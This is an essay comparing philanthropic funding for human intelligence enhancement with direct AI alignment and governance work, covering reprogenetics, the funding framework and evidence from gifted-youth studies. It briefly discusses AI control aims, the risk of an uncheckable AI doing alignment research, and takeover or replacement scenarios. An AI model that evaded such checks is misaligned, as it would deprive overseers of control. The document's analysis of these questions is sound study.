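# Funding human intelligence enhancement versus direct AI safety work

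## What is being compared, and how do funders compare causes?

Human intelligence enhancement means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means. A small group of researchers and donors wants to fund it with money meant to protect the world from artificial intelligence, on the theory that people far cleverer than anyone alive might be able to make AI safe. The decision is whether a funder worried about AI should give her next million dollars to alignment research, AI governance or enhancement.

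She worries about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and particularly about the share of it from AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Direct AI safety work consists of alignment research and AI governance, and it already has large backers. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the AI fund page of Coefficient Giving (the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy), lists more than 570 grants. The fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, efforts to bring more people into the field, and new projects that would matter most if powerful AI is close, but the page does not list enhancement.

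### Where the idea comes from

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a way of selecting embryos over many rounds in 2009. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large ones. MIRI was unsure whether this was good news when it announced the preprint in *New Paper* (2013). A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to build safe AI, but it might also speed up dangerous AI more than safety work, because work on dangerous AI is easier to split among many researchers. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares now support enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement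 to their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it a "highly leveraged option" that deserves far more investment. But they say the AI companies have to shut down first, since smarter humans are "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032".

### What the direct work buys

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Grants pay mostly for researchers' time and computing. One current example is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. According to the institute, the fund's first round gave over £27 million to over 60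 projects, up to £1 million each. The average grant was roughly £450,000, so the funder's million dollars would add one or two projects.

AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, invited bids for research and for training and mentorship programmes, among other things. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from around the world. At that rate, a million dollars would fund the dialogues for more than six years. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a grant of $11.5 million over two years to a big think tank, where a million dollars would cover about two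 months at the grant's rate.

### The routes to enhancement

People who favor intelligence enhancement as a response to AI risk want it to be strong enough to produce many people at or beyond the level of the best scientists in history. Removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ cheaply, but it does little for the top of the range, so it wouldn't serve this purpose. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) sets the target at seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205 at 15 points per standard deviation. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, and the world has about eight billion people.

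Benson-Tilsen, probably the most active advocate of human intelligence enhancement, puts most hope in reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for future children. Embryo selection is the only form clinics can offer today. Parents going through IVF choose among their embryos using genetic scores that predict disease risk or traits. The gains are small. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) puts the upper bound at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, assuming a score that captures a third of the variation in intelligence. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and siblings show about half the genetic variance of the general population, so the gain is 1.54 × √(1/3 × 1/2) × 15, or a little over 9 points. With a score that explains 12 percent of the variation, about what Benson-Tilsen reports for an existing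 one, the same calculation gives about 6.

Making eggs and sperm from stem cells would remove the limit on the number of embryos. It would also allow iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009. In this process, a laboratory picks the best embryo, turns its cells into eggs and sperm, combines those with others, and picks again. According to *Iterated embryo selection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), this fits several generations of selection into a fraction of one and could in theory shift a trait by several standard deviations. The obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. The EA Forum reports that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first birth from such eggs or sperm is 2033, and that child need not be enhanced.

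Germline editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Benson-Tilsen says scientists already know enough about which variants to target. They cannot yet give an engineered cell the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that tells a cell which genes to use, and without it a healthy baby cannot develop. If that problem were solved, raising the genetic score by ten standard deviations, through editing or selection, would raise IQ by a little over three standard deviations, or 50 points, by Benson-Tilsen's calculation. That is less than half of the seven-deviation target, so the rest would have to come from more accurate scores, a larger increase in the score, or parents who start well above average.

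Adults might be enhanced through gene editing or brain interfaces. Gene editing would put favourable variants into living brain cells. Researchers have no good way to deliver the editing machinery across the brain, the machinery damages DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations. Brain interfaces link neurons to electrodes. Present implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, but a major effect would probably take more than a million, and the electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Nobody knows how to program a computer to improve the thinking of a brain connected to it, so Benson-Tilsen is more interested in links between brain areas or between two people's brains.

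For a funder worried about AI, how long an effect takes to arrive matters as much as its size. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) estimated that it takes at least 20 to 25 years to get from birth to active research. Prodigies might take 15 to 20. The dates below use the 20-to-25-year figure. The date for editing also relies on Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), which treats the main pathways as plausibly feasible within two decades.

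| Route | Who benefits | Wait before that person can do research | Earliest plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A future child | 20–25 years from birth | About 2047–2052, with small gains |
| Eggs and sperm from stem cells | A future child | 20–25 years from birth, after the method works | About 2053–2058, if the first birth comes in 2033 |
| Germline editing | A future child | 20–25 years from birth, after the method works | As late as 2065–2070, if the method takes two decades |
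| Adult gene editing | Living adults | Little or none after treatment | No credible date |
| Brain interfaces | Living adults | Little after surgery and practice | No credible date |

The harm from the delay depends on the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe, which is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The world has a 60 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the next 25 years if the hazard rate is 2 percent a year, and a 28 percent chance if it is 5 percent.

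### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who want to compare unlike causes mostly use a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the mathematical version to Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a career-advice organisation, gives the definitions that most people now use:

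- Importance (or scale): how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
- Tractability (or solvability): if the resources going directly to the problem doubled, what fraction of it would they solve?
- Neglectedness: how much money or labour already goes directly to the problem? The less there is, the more neglected the problem; its size counts only under importance.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, writes the factors out as ratios, and the reason for multiplying them is then easy to see:

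(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

In an invented example, solving a problem completely is worth 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point is worth 10. Field A spends $100 million a year on the problem, and doubling that would solve 10 percent of it. Another $1 million is a 1 percent increase, which would solve a tenth of a percentage point and yield 1 unit. Field B spends $2 million a year on the same problem, and doubling that would solve only 1 percent of it. Another $1 million is a 50 percent increase, which would solve half a percentage point and yield 5 units. Field B is a tenth as tractable but fifty times as neglected, so the extra $1 million does five times as much good there.

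Advocates of enhancement hope that it resembles field B. If the funder cares only about AI risk, every option addresses the same problem, so importance roughly drops out and she is left comparing neglectedness and tractability. Both can mislead her. 80,000 Hours warns that a low budget is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Tractability depends on the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits progress. Adding more of any other input helps little. If alignment research lacks time more than it lacks brilliant people, enhancement that produces such people in 2055 will solve very little of the problem.

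Funders also have to decide what counts as the field's budget. Stem-cell biologists and fertility companies do a lot of relevant work for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours would leave that work out of the budget and lower the tractability score instead, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen sees the same work as an opportunity and advises funders to find the neglected pieces that would turn well-funded mainstream science into strong enhancement.

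Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how experience has led the organisation to put significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge in advance. The organisation also reports that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. It treats a 10 percent chance of a 30,000-fold social return as equal to a near-certain 3,000-fold one. These views favour enhancement more than the organisation's list of AI grants would suggest.

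### The next dollar, and what would have happened anyway

Funders need to compare marginal value, which is what the next dollar or person adds, rather than the average so far. The two differ because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Under that rule, the next million yields 1.4 units in invented field A and 5.8 in invented field B. Field B's second million yields 4.2, and its ninth yields 1.4, the same as the next million in field A. Field B's first eight million yield an average of 2.9 units per million, so a funder relying on that average might still rate it twice as highly as field A after its advantage had gone. Even a strong case for the first few million dollars of enhancement research therefore does not by itself justify the next fifty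 million.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), written for the UK's public research funder, notes that nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so evaluators have to estimate it. Suppose a stem-cell laboratory needs a million and has a 70 percent chance of raising it elsewhere. There is then a 30 percent chance that the laboratory gets the money only because of the grant, and a 70 percent chance that the grant frees another donor's million, in which case its value depends on where that million goes. The funder's own money has a counterfactual too. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* argues that a project can be credited only with what it achieves beyond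 what its donors' money would have achieved elsewhere.

### Three different proposals

People who argue about "funding enhancement" often have different proposals in mind, and the counterfactuals are what separate them.

Some funding for human intelligence enhancement is private investment for profit. Since 2023, several investors have backed embryo-screening or gene-editing companies because they expect parents to buy the service. This investment doesn't shrink any AI-safety budget, and it has to earn a return but need not reduce AI risk. That is a weakness for a funder concerned with AI risk, because a company will develop what parents want to buy soon, which may fall well short of strong enhancement.

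Another way to fund enhancement is to raise new money from people who would not otherwise have given to AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do this in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a public call to donors, investors, scientists and policymakers. Enhancement then only has to be a better use of the money than whatever the donor would have funded instead, such as a hospital wing. But money for enhancement may not all be new. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned $2–4 million of enhancement grants for 2026, also supports work on existential risk, so some of that money might have gone to AI safety anyway.

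The most demanding proposal is to move money out of AI-safety budgets. Benson-Tilsen comes close to this in *New cause area*, where he tells effective altruists that their current priorities are incorrect and that reprogenetics should get more resources, though he still ranks a pause in AI development first. Each million moved would otherwise fund one or two alignment projects or two months of a large think tank. Enhancement would have to reduce AI risk by more than that work would have, despite a delay of 20 years or more on every route for which a date is given.

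## What is the case for paying for enhancement out of AI-risk budgets?

The case for moving money from direct AI safety work to enhancement rests on six claims, which advocates mostly make in scattered essays and comment threads. Put in order, the claims are:

1. Alignment is too hard for today's researchers to solve before someone builds AGI.
2. The difficulty is intellectual. The field lacks ideas, and more money, computing or staff of the present kind would not supply them.
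3. Enhancement can produce people able to solve the problem, and some of them will choose to work on it.
4. Money can make strong enhancement arrive sooner.
5. The years gained matter, because there is a fair chance that AGI is still to come when the enhanced people are ready.
6. Few others are paying, so a grant adds something that would not have happened anyway.

The claims about alignment matter more because they both support enhancement and weaken the case for funding alignment research. If more money can still advance alignment research, a funder may hope that enhancement happens but have no reason to pay for it from the alignment budget.

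### How the premises combine

Some of these claims are independent. Whether laboratories can make healthy eggs from stem cells does not depend on how hard alignment is, and neither affects whether AGI is ten or fifty years away. A funder can ask a biologist about the first question and an AI researcher about the other two.

Other claims are linked, and some of them conflict. If alignment is harder, present researchers are more likely to fail, but enhanced ones are also less likely to succeed. The argument works only if the problem is too hard for the best living researchers but not for somewhat smarter ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research that anyone who thinks AI systems as good at research as the top human experts would fail at alignment needs to explain why enhanced humans would do better. If AGI arrives late, enhanced children have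 time to grow up, but ordinary researchers also get those decades to work on the problem. And if few others fund enhancement because they looked into it and decided that money would not help, that is evidence against the claim that money can speed it up.

Because of these links, a funder should estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. If the funder gives each premise 90 percent on that basis, the probability that all six are true is 53 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 26 percent, and at 70 percent each, it is 12 percent.

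One supporter, who describes work on genetic enhancement as a "life plan for solving the alignment problem", gave it a 20 to 30 percent chance of a major impact but added that this might be too optimistic. The estimate appeared in a comment on *Genetic enhancement*, a post about strategy for a world in which AGI comes fairly late. A major impact requires that the technology works, enough parents adopt it, the traits they choose help safety more than danger, and the children grow up before AGI arrives. If these four conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 67 to 74 percent to give a 20 to 30 percent chance overall.

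The case for enhancement can hold even if its premises are unlikely to all be true, because alignment research also needs several things to go right. Somebody has to find a method that works, find it in time and get the AI companies to use it. The funder has to multiply each option's probability of success by the amount of risk it would remove if everything went right, then compare the results. Each premise can be plausible while the conclusion is not, because all of them have to hold, which people often overlook.

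### What the advocates argue

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project. He thinks humanity is like a card player who is far behind and can win only by drawing one of a few cards, called "outs". Such a player should play as if an out will come, because small improvements to a losing hand still lose. In the comments on *New cause area*, he writes that alignment is nowhere near on track and that more resources basically don't help at the moment. He ranks a pause in AI development first, but a pause would only give humanity more time. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his list of ways enhancement could do harm, explains that a pause might not hold forever because theorists can look for new kinds of AI on ordinary computers, which are harder for regulators to find than a giant datacentre. Humanity therefore also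 needs a plan for what follows the pause, and enhancement is one of the few outs he sees.

He says the marginal dollar is "much better spent" on a global ban on AGI research, on enhancement, or on both, than on alignment research, though he calls this opinion controversial. He is also unsure whether enhanced people would do more good by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe. The third premise can therefore be weaker, because they would need to find only one of several ways to make the world safe.

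The analogy is flawed because a card player knows which cards win, whereas Benson-Tilsen is relying on his own judgement that ordinary alignment work does almost nothing. He bases it on long experience and on the agreement of what he calls a significant part of the field. He is well placed to judge, but so are others who disagree, including Carlsmith. If they are right, small gains in alignment matter, and there is less reason to gamble on something as remote as enhancement.

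Yudkowsky and Soares focus more on judgement. They think current researchers cannot reliably tell a sound alignment scheme from one that only looks sound, much as alchemists could not tell that they were nowhere near making gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. With superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they expect the first serious mistake to kill everyone, so somebody has to be right in advance. Einstein's discovery of general relativity from very little evidence suggests that people can occasionally do this. Humans one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares reject handing the job to AI because an AI able to do it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

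They want a halt to AI development first, and it would have to last while many enhanced researchers work for years or decades. They say such people could not win a race against the AI companies. On this view, a funder who puts the chance of a long halt at 20 percent can't put the chance of the premise about timing any higher. They also call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, and they offer it as the most promising of several paths that avoid AI. None of this is a reason to take money from AI governance, which is how a halt would come about. If any budget should shrink, it is the one for technical alignment research, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that they would agree.

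The two versions also differ over who the enhanced people are. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of visibly altruistic people working inside a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone may use the technology, because he thinks restricting it to people of good character would be unworkable and wrong. He wants parents to use reprogenetics for their children's sake, with AI risk as a background motive. A grant on his terms would buy a more able population, some of whom might work on AI risk. This seems more realistic, and it makes the third premise harder to satisfy.

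The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" is motivated by the fear that AI could replace the human species. The fund groups enhancement with clothing, antibiotics and eyeglasses, and calls it an "alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", both economically and ecologically. The round covers technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. This argument does not depend on alignment being too hard, but it is the weakest of the three for spending AI-risk money on enhancement. It would require very large biological gains, because developers can copy an AI system thousands of times and run it faster, and the fund does not estimate how far enhancement would close the gap.

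The round accounts for about a tenth of the $20–40 million the organisers planned to distribute in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, funds both this round and the main one. This round runs alongside similar ones for climate change and animal welfare.

### Lower risk without solving alignment

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives reasons to expect that enhancement would make the world safer even if no enhanced person ever solves alignment. These reasons matter because they don't depend on the claims about alignment research.

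One argument is that people would have less reason to rush. The main public argument for AGI is that it would bring cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of very able people were already delivering these things, AI companies would have less motive and less excuse to gamble. A commenter on *New cause area* replied that companies build AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available much sooner than any cohort of clever children. Benson-Tilsen admits being quite uncertain about this. The commenter seems right about the present race, since investors who hope for a return within a few years are unlikely to wait until 2050 for very able people to deliver these benefits.

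Enhancement might also reduce AI risk by improving institutions. A richer and more capable society could spare more people to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith calls the general health of a civilisation its "backdrop capacity", which includes its public reasoning, its government and its ability to settle conflicts. He thinks it affects technical progress on safety, the accuracy of risk estimates and developers' restraint. As evidence that abundance improves institutions, Benson-Tilsen cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more liberty and less war. This evidence is thin, because the same growth also paid for nuclear weapons and AI.

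Enhancement might also strengthen restraint directly. Someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and Benson-Tilsen thinks cleverer AI researchers would likewise see the danger in their own work. Those who didn't would find it hard to dismiss warnings from many people cleverer and better informed than themselves. If enhancement were cheap and widespread, the majority who do not want AGI would also get better at policing the minority who build it. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about AI risk, though the warnings are no longer obscure. The commenter infers that good strategic sense has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

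All these routes rest on a simple argument called the reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent would not lower existential risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He says this is no proof. His first premise is open to doubt, since a much less intelligent humanity might never have managed to build AI. One of the harms he lists is also a reason to doubt the second premise, because institutions have adapted to people as they are and a rapid change could leave them unable to cope. Even if the test succeeds, it gives only the direction of the effect, and a funder choosing between two grants needs the size. Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhanced people might speed up dangerous AI too, and any risk they add must be subtracted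 from the benefit.

### The rival positions

Carlsmith would do direct safety work first and have AI do much of it. He wants to build an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people may be able to do it even if they can't build the superintelligence. The system would work quickly and in many copies, which enhanced people with biological brains could not do, and the technology to enhance people would be slow to arrive. Carlsmith supports "suitably ethical and cautious" work on enhancement, but thinks it "unwise to bank on" a pause long enough for that work to produce results.

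His position has an advantage even if alignment turns out to be too hard. Failed alignment research can produce evidence of how hard the problem is, which could help persuade governments to stop AI development. Enhancement depends on such a stop, so some direct work is worth funding even for someone who accepts all six premises.

Other people would leave enhancement until aligned AI exists. A commenter on *New cause area* proposes making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement faster and more safely than people could. This argument is hard to answer if AGI is close. If alignment succeeds soon, today's enhancement grants will have provided only a small head start on something AI could supply quickly, and if it fails soon, the enhanced children will never grow up to do research. Early spending is therefore useful mainly if AGI is decades away. However, aligned AI cannot help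 with aligning the first AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which considers how society should prepare for very rapid AI progress, makes the general point that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), also prefers AI to come first. He argues that making sure vastly enhanced humans share our values is a deeper problem than aligning AI, unless we assume that our descendants have some special access to human values. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to keep human values, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares would raise intelligence slowly, and they concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. The two sides disagree partly because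 Millidge has in mind IQs that might reach 300 or more, while Yudkowsky and Soares want people a step or two past Einstein. For the smaller change, Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing, since the cleverest people so far have had recognisably human motives.

Some people regard enhancement as a minor extra. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A child born in 2027 would be 13 by 2040, so the main plan has little use for enhancement. A reader asked why enhancement was also missing from Plan S, the scenario's sketch of a longer shutdown.

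One of the scenario's authors replied that enhancement is only one way for the world to be better prepared in a few decades. Better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe might also help. The author added that enhancement would anger people, and so would bring it up only if it seemed important. The reader answered that the extra time is for enhancement, by which they meant raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations. The author thought this almost impossible within 30 years. The commenter who would align AI first applies the author's view to funding, calling enhancement a "secondary strategy" that might deserve a portion of the money as a hedge.

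The map below gives each position's first priority and the development that would do it most damage.

| Position | Holder | What should come first | What would weaken it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement is an out | Benson-Tilsen | A pause or ban on AGI research, with enhancement under way | Steady progress on alignment by ordinary researchers |
| Stop, then enhance | Yudkowsky and Soares | Shutting down frontier AI development | No halt, or a halt of only a few years |
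| Keep pace with AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund organisers | Enhancement alongside AI-safety work | AI that improves faster than biology can follow |
| Direct work first | Carlsmith | AI that can safely do alignment research | Alignment research by AI that nobody can check |
| AI before enhancement | Millidge | Aligned AI | A halt lasting decades, with alignment still unsolved |
| A minor extra | An author of *AI 2040* | Slowing AI and preparing in several ways | A long halt in which the other preparations achieve little |

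## Is intelligence what alignment research lacks most?

The second premise in the case for enhancement is that alignment research lacks ideas that only more capable people could supply. If so, ability is what most limits the field, and output should rise steeply with ability even among the best researchers, so that a handful of people account for most of the progress. Output should also barely increase when funders add money, computing power or more staff like those the field already has.

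The weak version of the premise is that abler researchers would contribute more, and the strong version is that the field needs abler people rather than more people. Suppose each researcher independently has a small chance p of finding a solution over a career. The chance that at least one of n researchers succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, a field of 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance. An enhanced person with a 1 in 100 chance would add about as much as a hundred ordinary researchers, but a funder could get the same result by hiring a hundred more people. The strong version is true only if p is so close to zero that no realistic number of hires would make up for it.

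Advocates of enhancement believe something like the strong version. The field's failure to solve alignment so far is poor evidence for it, because if p were 1 in 10,000, a field of 1,000 researchers would still fail nine times in ten. Better evidence might come from alignment organisations, which know what they lack, and from psychologists' measurements of how output changes with ability in other sciences.

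### What else could be scarce

Ability has at least six rivals, and greater ability would relieve some of them more than others.

| Possible constraint | What one would see if it were binding | Would abler people relieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed paradigm | Research agendas that don't build on one another | Probably, if new paradigms come from unusual individuals |
| No feedback on whether a proposal works | Disputes that no experiment settles | Partly, if they need less feedback or design better tests |
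| Few senior mentors and managers | Money for posts that organisations can't fill well | Only once they are senior themselves |
| Computing and access to models | Researchers who can't run the experiments they have designed | Very little |
| Time | Sound projects that finish too late | Only if they work much faster |
| Adoption by AI companies | Safety methods that work but never reach the products | Very little |

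Several of these constraints can limit progress at once. If a field can properly test only three proposals a year and its researchers already produce ten, doubling the number of proposals would not increase the number tested.

### Whom alignment organisations want to hire

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 people about what the field's employers need. They were hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions, so he doesn't report how many people gave each answer.

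Technical organisations had a major shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own agenda and need almost no supervision, and they turn away promising juniors. Extra money helps little, as advocates of intelligence enhancement would predict, but because mentors are scarce. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount prevented it.

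Employers found research taste the hardest skill to cultivate. It means picking promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. This is the closest thing in the interviews to what advocates of enhancement say is missing, but it is unclear how much of it is intelligence. Employers trusted having worked with someone more than credentials, interviews or even publications, and some complained that a three-month fellowship is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. This suggests that something other than raw ability makes the difference, since a test could measure raw ability in an afternoon. But applicants to these jobs are all able, so a test might separate them poorly even if ability mattered a great deal.

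The interviews also bear on the field's lack of a paradigm. MATS sorts people into Connectors, who create new lines of research, Iterators, who run experiments quickly within existing ones, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help others work. Its earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), drew on 31 interviews and found that safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers. Technical employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. He thinks that training people who can set agendas may already do more for the field than training people to work on existing ones. In the comments under his report, a member of the team adds that most organisations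 are founded by one Connector and that everyone else in them iterates. This gives some support to the case for enhancement, since it suggests that a few people set the direction for everyone else.

Access and adoption look like separate problems. A company that wants its model to produce less harmful output has to avoid making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to Teichman, nobody outside the leading companies can study this work. It takes senior software engineers with years in industry, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff. Employers also suggested giving fellows shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on, so lack of access holds back some newcomers, but the interviews don't show whether it matters more than the shortage of mentors. Time could limit even enhanced researchers, since Yudkowsky and Soares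 expect them to need years or decades.

This evidence tells us more about what the present agendas need than about what the whole problem requires. Managers ask for the kinds of people they could hire, and none of them would advertise for someone with an IQ of 205. An advocate of intelligence enhancement who thinks the present agendas are making no progress can accept every answer in the interviews and reply that employers are describing what would speed up work that won't solve the problem. MATS also has some reason to notice shortages of talent, because it trains researchers.

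The shortage of senior people may ease without human intelligence enhancement. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field, and concludes that such people are now arriving. Interviews with people trying to get in can't show whether organisations will be able to use them. Still, an experienced manager who joins the field this year can start mentoring decades before an enhanced child could.

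### Does more ability help people who are already very able?

In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators signed a letter in *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. If they were right, enhancement would be close to useless for alignment research. The main evidence against their claim comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971.

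*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains how SMPY works. Children in the top 1 percent have IQs from about 137 to over 200, but ordinary school tests hide these large differences because all of them score near the maximum. SMPY therefore gave the SAT, the American college-entrance test, to children of 12 or 13, four or five years younger than the students it was designed for. The study has more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts, one of them made up of graduate students, and its directors planned to follow them for 50 years. It is still running, and *Study Updates* (Benbow and Lubinski, 2026) told participants from the 1970s that their next survey will start in January 2027.

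The first three cohorts are successively more able, and the share with doctorates by age 33 rises with ability.

| Ability at 12–13 | People in the analysis | Any doctorate (men / women) | Doctorate in maths, engineering, computing or physical science (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1,383 | 26% / 21% | 5.6% / 1.4% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 592 | 31% / 32% | 13.1% / 2.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in maths | 293 | 50% / 60% | 28.0% / 10.0% |

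About 1 percent of Americans earn a doctorate, including those in law and medicine. The share of men with a doctorate in the mathematical and physical fields rises fivefold from the first row to the last. The last row includes only 24 women, so their percentages are rough.

These cohorts grew up at different times and in different parts of the country, which might explain some of the gap, so the researchers also compared people within the first two cohorts. Children in the top quarter averaged 620 on the maths SAT and those in the bottom quarter averaged 455. More than 20 years later, the top quarter was ahead on doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities. Getting into graduate school doesn't fully explain the advantage of high scorers. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park et al., 2008) followed 1,586 people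 from the top 1 percent for over 25 years and grouped them by highest degree. Within each group, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude in *Intellectual Precocity* that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops helping. They also report on 320 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning, nearly all with estimated IQs of 160 or more. Of these, 44 percent had a doctorate, 24 percent had published in a peer-reviewed journal, 15 percent had a patent and 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme, 9 percent had a patent and 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university.

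Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1 percent of a sample from the top 1 percent as a whole had tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test. The sample was 1,037 men and 613 women, then aged 53 and 48, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*. The most able SMPY group had nearly twice the rate of tenure at a younger age, while the Duke group had about the same rate as the top 1 percent sample.

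The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) is good evidence that more ability keeps helping, but much weaker evidence that ability is the binding constraint on anything. Most of the differences it found are between twofold and fivefold, and if one person is worth five others, a funder can hire the five, provided somebody can supervise them. The strong version of the premise requires a threshold of ability below which nobody finds solutions and above which some people do. SMPY found no such threshold, but it could hardly have found one, because it measured achievements such as doctorates and patents, which ordinary able people also earn.

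### From test scores to a new field of science

The SMPY evidence is correlational, and some of the participants' later success may have come from opportunities their scores gave them. SMPY offered them special educational opportunities as well as tests, and schools and universities notice high scorers. The sample is also selective. Most participants had to score in the top 3 percent on a school test before they could take the SAT, and Nature (2016) reported concerns that such searches miss children, especially in poor and rural districts. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* notes that random samples of gifted people have produced the same findings.

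A single test also misses some gifted people. Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, begun in the 1920s, tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. Lubinski and Benbow blame the heavily verbal test and think a maths test would have identified both. One of SMPY's own participants won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, at 31.

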